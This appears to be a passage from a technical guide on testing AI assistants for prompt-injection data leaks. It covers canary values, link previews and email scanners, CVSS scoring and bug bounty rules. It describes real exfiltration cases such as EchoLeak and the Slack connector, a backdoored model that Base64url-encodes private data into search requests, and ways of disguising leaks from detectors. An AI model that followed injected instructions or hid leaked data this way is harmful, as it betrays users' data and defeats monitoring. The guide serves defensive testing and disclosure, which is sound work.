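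A loose rule can make a scanner report its own activity as a finding. In *When “Vulnerable” Isn’t Vulnerable* (2026), All About InfoSec describes a Nuclei template that reported an interaction even though the target had sent nothing. Nuclei had looked up the planted host name itself, and the template did not check where the lookup came from. ProjectDiscovery fixed the template after receiving the report.

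Burp reports any callback as an issue to investigate, though PortSwigger's reference page gives DNS callbacks a typical severity of only "Information". Some older ratings were much higher. In *External service interaction (DNS)*, PortSwigger's support staff told Iftikher (2016) that the issue was "high severity". In 2021, Burp gave Anil's lookup a severity of "High" and a confidence of "Certain". The confidence rating presumably described whether the lookup had happened rather than whether it was dangerous.

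A callback does not always come from the target site. PortSwigger's reference page lists email link scanners among the possible sources, so the statement in one of the company's tutorials that a callback "confirms that the target site made a request" is too strong as a general rule.

Even if the target did make the request, it may have been designed to do so. Divyesh (2017) asked about such findings in *Is external service interaction vulnerability exploitable*, and PortSwigger's support staff replied that many social networks fetch URLs to make thumbnails. Burp would report these fetches, but they are not a vulnerability if the developers have built the feature securely.

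### Leaks that a search can miss

Sometimes a firewall recognises the callback server's domain and blocks a leak before it arrives. PortSwigger periodically adds domains to its public Collaborator server for this reason, and testers can avoid the problem by using a less familiar domain. The server also needs a valid security certificate, because without one a program may look up the host name, start to connect and then stop.

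The assistant's own safeguards can also block a request, so it is worth searching any record of attempted requests for the canary value too.

Encoding can hide a value that did arrive. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes an attack in which a model with a hidden backdoor converts private data to Base64url, a text encoding suitable for URLs, and sends it in what looks like an ordinary search request. In standard Base64, which is very similar, the canary value `4be19c07d2a84f31` becomes `NGJlMTljMDdkMmE4NGYzMQ==`. The tester has to decode the contents of the request before searching them, because a search for this encoded form can miss the value. Base64 encodes characters in groups of three, so if the model adds one character in front of the value before encoding it, the result looks different.

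*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) gives a useful rule for finding 16-character canaries in a model's output. The search removes everything except letters and digits, so it finds a value even if the model puts hyphens or spaces in it. It also decodes one layer of Base64 in suitable pieces of text. The search would miss a value that the model encoded twice, reversed or split between requests.

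The disguises for testing leak detectors in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) include reversed text, fragments, hexadecimal encoding and lookalike letters from other alphabets. No search will cover every disguise, but a tester can at least check for those specified in the injected instruction. A request containing a long string that the tester can't explain is worth inspecting by hand.

To find partial leaks, the tester can search for every eight-character substring of the canary value. A 16-character value contains nine of them. In the log of 10,000 requests, with each value checked only against requests from its own test run, the expected number of accidental matches is about 0.01. Searching for four-character substrings would produce far too many accidental matches. If the instruction asks for the value in pieces shorter than eight characters, the tester should look at all the requests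 from that test run together and try to reassemble the value.

One of the patterns Promptfoo lists for its plugin puts the data after a # sign in the URL, a part that the web request leaves out. A script on the attacker's page could still read the data in a browser and send it on. If the callback server returns a blank page, the tester will see only a visit to the URL, without the data.

Filters can discard real leaks that the server recorded. If two of the three leaks in the invented example had arrived through Microsoft's servers, discarding requests from Microsoft's network would have cut the observed leak rate from 1.5% to 0.5%. A time limit like the one in *Trojan Horse* is unnecessary if each run has a new canary value, because the value identifies the run.

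Once the tester has searched the complete log, including decoded text, it is safe to combine duplicate requests and label those from known scanners.

A random string also can't reveal every kind of leak. An assistant could tell an attacker that a company plans to buy a competitor without copying any phrases from the original email. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* includes paraphrases among its disguises, but a random string such as `4be19c07d2a84f31` can't be paraphrased. To detect paraphrased leaks, the tester can plant an invented fact, such as a takeover and its date, and have a person read the requests for any mention of it.

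## When an automated fetch is itself the vulnerability

A canary value in the callback server's log proves that data got out, but it doesn't settle whether the program that fetched the URL is part of the flaw. An automated fetch is a vulnerability if it meets three conditions:

- The request, or a series of requests, conveys private data.
- Someone not entitled to the data can read it.
- The data goes out without an informed action by the user.

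An action is informed if the user knew what data would go to whom. A click is often not enough to show this. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attack on Slack's own AI assistant in which the user had to click a link that the assistant had written, but had no reason to think the link contained private data. This is a real leak, but the user's browser sent the request, not an automated fetcher.

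Approving an agent's action may not be enough either. In the attack on Anthropic's Slack connector, a user might approve a message to a private channel, agreeing to show it to a few colleagues but not to send an API key to an outside website. ChatGPT's warning about unverified links comes closer to informed approval because it displays the URL and explains the risk.

| Case | Private data in the request | Reader not entitled to it | What the user did | Is the automated fetch a vulnerability? |
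|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack previews a static link | No | None | Posted the link | No |
| Slack previews an agent's link containing an API key | Yes | The attacker | Asked the agent to analyse a file | Yes |
| EchoLeak | Yes | The attacker | Asked Copilot a question | Yes |
| Attack on Slack AI | Yes | The attacker | Clicked a link | No, but the assistant has a flaw |
| A scanner publishes a password reset link on urlscan.io | Yes | Anyone who searches the site | Nothing | Yes, but not in an AI system |
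| A security vendor receives a secret and does not publish it | Yes | None, if the company has agreed to share such data | Varies | No |

The security vendor is the hardest case to judge. Suppose an assistant adds the canary value to the end of a link that Safe Links has rewritten, and the value reaches Microsoft's server but goes no further. The company using Safe Links has chosen Microsoft to inspect its links, so Microsoft is arguably entitled to receive the value. That judgment would change if the vendor opened the URL and so passed the value to the attacker, or if its other customers could search its stored URLs. Even if nobody else can read the value, the tester should report that the assistant obeyed the injected instruction.

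The three conditions cover only leaks. A scanner that unsubscribes a reader or uses up a password reset link does harm without leaking data.

### The dispute over who is responsible

When an agent puts a secret in a URL and Slack fetches that URL, both products have contributed to the leak.

NVD's *CVE-2025-34072 Detail* (2025) places the flaw on the agent's side. It lists Anthropic's connector as the vulnerable product and mentions Slack's bots only as the programs that send the requests. VulnCheck classified the flaw as exposure of sensitive information, which is clearly right, and as improper input validation, which fits less well because the fix was to turn off two preview settings. Checking links against a list of approved domains would also have helped, though. Because a CVE entry has to identify an affected product, this one is weak evidence that Slack had no responsibility.

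Slack's documentation also leaves it to the agent's developer to turn previews off. Slack argues that a person would have to copy sensitive data into a message by hand, whereas an attacker can get a model to do it without the user's consent. That is a good reason for developers to be careful, and an equally good reason for Slack to treat links from agents differently from links from people.

Apostol takes the opposite view, that the core problem is that messaging platforms trust URLs generated within them. The main argument for this view is that a chat app could protect every agent with one change, while the alternative depends on thousands of developers knowing about the risk.

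Slack can already tell an app's messages from a person's. Developers can build custom previews for their own websites, and Slack notifies their app when someone posts a matching link. Slack says it doesn't notify the app when the message came from an app or integration. But by default, its ordinary crawler fetches links posted by both people and apps.

Slack could turn link previews off by default for all apps, since it may not know which ones use a language model. Previews are useful in many automated messages, so developers could turn them back on. Some developers would have to update their code, but agents whose developers had never heard of the problem would be safer.

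In its article, PromptArmor says chat apps should offer preview settings to developers, and developers should use them or pass the choice on to users. This divides responsibility more evenly than Apostol reports; in Apostol's account, PromptArmor puts most of it on the platforms. By PromptArmor's standard, the agent's side was at fault in the two best-documented cases, because Slack and Telegram already offered the necessary settings.

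Shared responsibility is the most convincing of these views. Either side can stop the automatic request, but neither can count on the other to do it. Only the agent's side can deal with the original fault, that the model followed injected instructions.

Each company involved can also truthfully say that its own product worked as designed. When PromptArmor reported the attack on Slack AI, Slack replied that members could search public channels and that this was "intended behavior". Willison (2024) took the reply as a sign that Slack didn't yet understand the problem. The search feature did work as intended, but the attacker had used it to pass instructions to a model that could also read private messages.

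EchoLeak raised no such dispute because Microsoft ran both the assistant and the service that fetched the URL.

### How a preview changes the severity

A preview can turn a one-click leak into a zero-click leak because, as PromptArmor points out, it makes the same type of network request as a click. An email scan can have the same effect, and in both cases the assistant's behavior is unchanged.

Severity scores take this into account. Version 3.1 of CVSS, the scoring system introduced earlier, calculates how easy an attack is by multiplying five numbers:

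exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × complexity × privileges × user interaction

The value for user interaction is 0.85 if the attack needs none and 0.62 if it needs some. Suppose an attack works over the internet, is easy to carry out and needs no account. It exposes private data in one system but can't alter anything, which gives it an impact of 3.60. The score is the sum of exploitability and impact, rounded up to one decimal place:

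No interaction: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 + 3.60 ≈ 7.5

One click: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 + 3.60 ≈ 6.5

The click lowers the score by one point, from "high" to "medium". Without the click, and with the other answers unchanged, SearchLeak's score would also have been 7.5 instead of 6.5, still below "critical".

In its severity table for AI systems, Microsoft similarly rates prompt injection that steals another user's data as "Critical" if it needs no user interaction and "Important" if it needs one or more clicks. SearchLeak's "Critical" label doesn't fit this rule, but Microsoft describes the table as a guideline and also considers how easy an attack is.

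A "zero-click" attack can still require the user to do something. EchoLeak, for example, needed the employee to ask Copilot a question. CVSS 4.0 can describe this better because its user interaction metric has three values. CERT/CC's *User Interaction* defines "None" as requiring no action from any human except the attacker, "Passive" as requiring limited, involuntary interaction with the system and the attacker's material, and "Active" as requiring specific, conscious steps or actions that defeat a protection.

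"Passive" seems to fit a case where a user's ordinary question leads the assistant to a malicious email. It would also have suited the Slack connector better than the "None" that VulnCheck assigned. "Active" would fit a case where the user clicks through a warning about an unverified link. "None" fits an assistant that reads mail as it arrives and posts a summary in a channel with link previews turned on.

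The connector's 9.3 is a CVSS 4.0 score, whereas EchoLeak's 9.3 is a CVSS 3.1 score, so the matching numbers don't show that anyone judged the two flaws equally severe. NVD has not published its own score for the connector.

Rehberger asked several chatbots to score the connector. According to Embrace The Red, ChatGPT gave it 9.1 and Grok gave it 9.3, both using CVSS 3.1. Both had chosen the same answers to the basic questions, for which the formula gives 8.6. Gemini used CVSS 4.0, chose "Passive" for user interaction and arrived at 8.7. A tester who puts a score in a bug report should include the answers behind it, so that readers can check the calculation and see what the tester assumed about the user.

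### What bug bounty programmes require

A bug bounty is a reward a company pays to outsiders who report flaws in its products. The main AI companies' bounty rules differ in how often an attack must work and how much it may require the user to do.

In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty that covers attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's agent and leaks sensitive information. To qualify, an attack must work at least 50% of the time. The announcement doesn't distinguish leaks that need a click from those that don't. Anyone testing MCP connectors must also follow the terms of service of any third party involved, which would include Slack if the agent posts there.

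OpenAI doesn't specify a number of trials, and a small test can't show much about a 50% threshold. If the canary value arrives in 7 of 10 runs, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate is about 40% to 89%. With 15 of 20, it is about 53% to 89%, which is much better evidence that the rate is above 50%.

The threshold also excludes some leaks that would be useful to an attacker. The attack in the invented mailbox example, which succeeds 1.5% of the time, would be far below OpenAI's threshold, even though an attacker could keep trying. The rule is a sensible way to limit reports that staff cannot reproduce, but a company that uses the assistant shouldn't adopt it as a measure of acceptable risk.

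Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* requires that flaws in the consumer version of Copilot be reproducible on the latest version. Microsoft asks for a description of the attack and the conversation ID, which a tester gets by typing `/id` in the chat. It typically doesn't reward attacks that affect only the attacker or that need "extensive or unlikely user actions". An attack that needs an ordinary click can still earn a reward, but it may be smaller. The maximum reward for information disclosure is $12,000 for a Critical flaw and $6,000 for an Important one.

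Microsoft's programme includes Copilot on WhatsApp and Telegram, where another company's software may build the link preview. Microsoft excludes flaws based on third parties unless they have a qualifying security impact on its own service. A tester who receives a canary value from Telegram's preview bot should therefore show that Copilot wrote the value into the link, rather than rely on the callback alone.

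Microsoft 365 Copilot, the target of EchoLeak, had a separate programme for participants in a hacking event between 17 February and 18 March 2026. The programme excluded agents that users had built insecurely and flaws that Microsoft could address by changing only the documentation. Slack responded to the problem with link previews by adding a warning for developers and leaving the default unchanged. Under a rule like Microsoft's on documentation, that response could have disqualified a report.

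Google started its AI reward programme in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek, it pays up to $15,000 for reports of flaws that allow the theft of sensitive data from Google's flagship and standard products. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* explains that a flaw qualifies only if interaction with a generative AI system is integral to it. A leak caused only by a mail scanner would not qualify.

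Google's test for user interaction is close to a test for informed action. Briefly's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists attacks that leak sensitive information "without user approval". A person who clicks a link may not have approved sending the data hidden in it, so the wording could cover some one-click leaks.

Google doesn't pay for reports of problems it already knows about. Willison (2025) writes that Google listed data theft through prompt injection as a known issue in Antigravity, its coding tool, while it worked on a fix. Bug reports about this issue were therefore ineligible for payment, even though the leak was real.

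Anthropic requires detailed reports with reproducible steps and doesn't reward a report if its staff can't use it to reproduce the problem. How the company classifies a leak can matter too. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* describes how Rehberger got Claude to upload a user's private data to Rehberger's Anthropic account. Anthropic first called this a "model safety issue" rather than a security vulnerability, then acknowledged that such reports were in scope. Anthropic's servers are normally a legitimate destination, but the attacker could read the data there.

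### Leaks that depend on the customer's scanner

Suppose an assistant emails a colleague a link containing the canary value, and the company's email gateway opens the link. The assistant's developer might object that this is a deployment problem because other customers have different gateways, the developer can't reproduce the result on its own systems, and the company could change its scanner's settings.

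Parts of the scoring system and the bounty rules support this objection. CVSS 4.0 has a metric for whether an attack depends on particular conditions. Tenable's *CVSSv4 Is Coming* explains that a value of "None" typically means the product is vulnerable in any configuration, so "None" would be wrong for a zero-click leak that needs a certain gateway. Microsoft also excludes flaws based on user configuration from its Copilot rewards.

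The attacker gets the data even if a security scanner opens the link instead of a person. An attacker doesn't need to know which email gateway a company uses, because they can send the same email to many companies. If 20 out of 100 vulnerable companies have a gateway that opens such links, the attacker can get data from those 20 without a click and wait for people to click at the other 80. Opening links is normal behaviour for a security scanner, so a developer should expect some customers to have one that does it.

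Microsoft's general severity guide for client and server software offers some support for this reply. If a flaw has a more serious result when combined with intended behaviour, Microsoft rates it at the higher level. OpenAI also includes link previews among the ways a URL can leak data in the background, so it evidently considers other companies' fetchers relevant to the safety of its agents.

The assistant causes the leak by writing private data into an outside link, which it could do at any company. A gateway that opens the link automatically makes the leak more severe because no one has to click. The tester can report a one-click leak in the assistant and add that the leak needs no click at companies with such a gateway. The developer can then reproduce the one-click version without the customer's gateway.

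If the gateway takes a password reset link from ordinary mail and publishes it, the developer is right that the assistant had no part in the leak. The report should go to the company and its security vendor.

### What to put in a bug report

A report that says only "the server received a callback" leaves the developer unable to tell a leak from a scan. It should cover four matters:

- the fetcher that made the request, with its user agent, its IP address and the evidence for identifying it
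- the configuration, including software versions, preview and approval settings, any email gateway, and which settings were defaults
- the data received, with the full URL and the canary value it contained
- the result with the fetcher disabled

The comparison with the fetcher disabled is the easiest to leave out, but it shows what changing the settings would achieve. Suppose a tester runs an attack on an assistant that posts in Slack, using a new canary value each time. The figures in this example are invented.

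| Slack previews | Runs | Assistant posted a link with the canary value | Callback server received the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Off | 20 | 14 | 0 |

Turning off previews stopped the automatic leak, but the assistant still put the value in a link in 14 runs, about as often as before. When the tester opened one of those links by hand, the value arrived. The report can therefore state that the assistant has a one-click leak, which Slack's previews turn into a zero-click leak.

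If the value had kept arriving with previews off, another program would have been fetching the links, and the tester would have needed to find it before recommending the setting as a fix. If the assistant had stopped writing the links, something other than the previews would probably have changed between the two sets of runs.

Sometimes the tester can't disable the fetcher. In EchoLeak, for example, a customer couldn't have turned off the Teams service, but a tester could have blocked the test browser from contacting it. If Copilot still wrote the image address and the callbacks stopped, that would be evidence that the data had been going through Teams.

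The report should also give the number of runs and tell the developer to use a new canary value for each one. Otherwise, Slack's cache could hide the leak, and the developer might close the report as impossible to reproduce.
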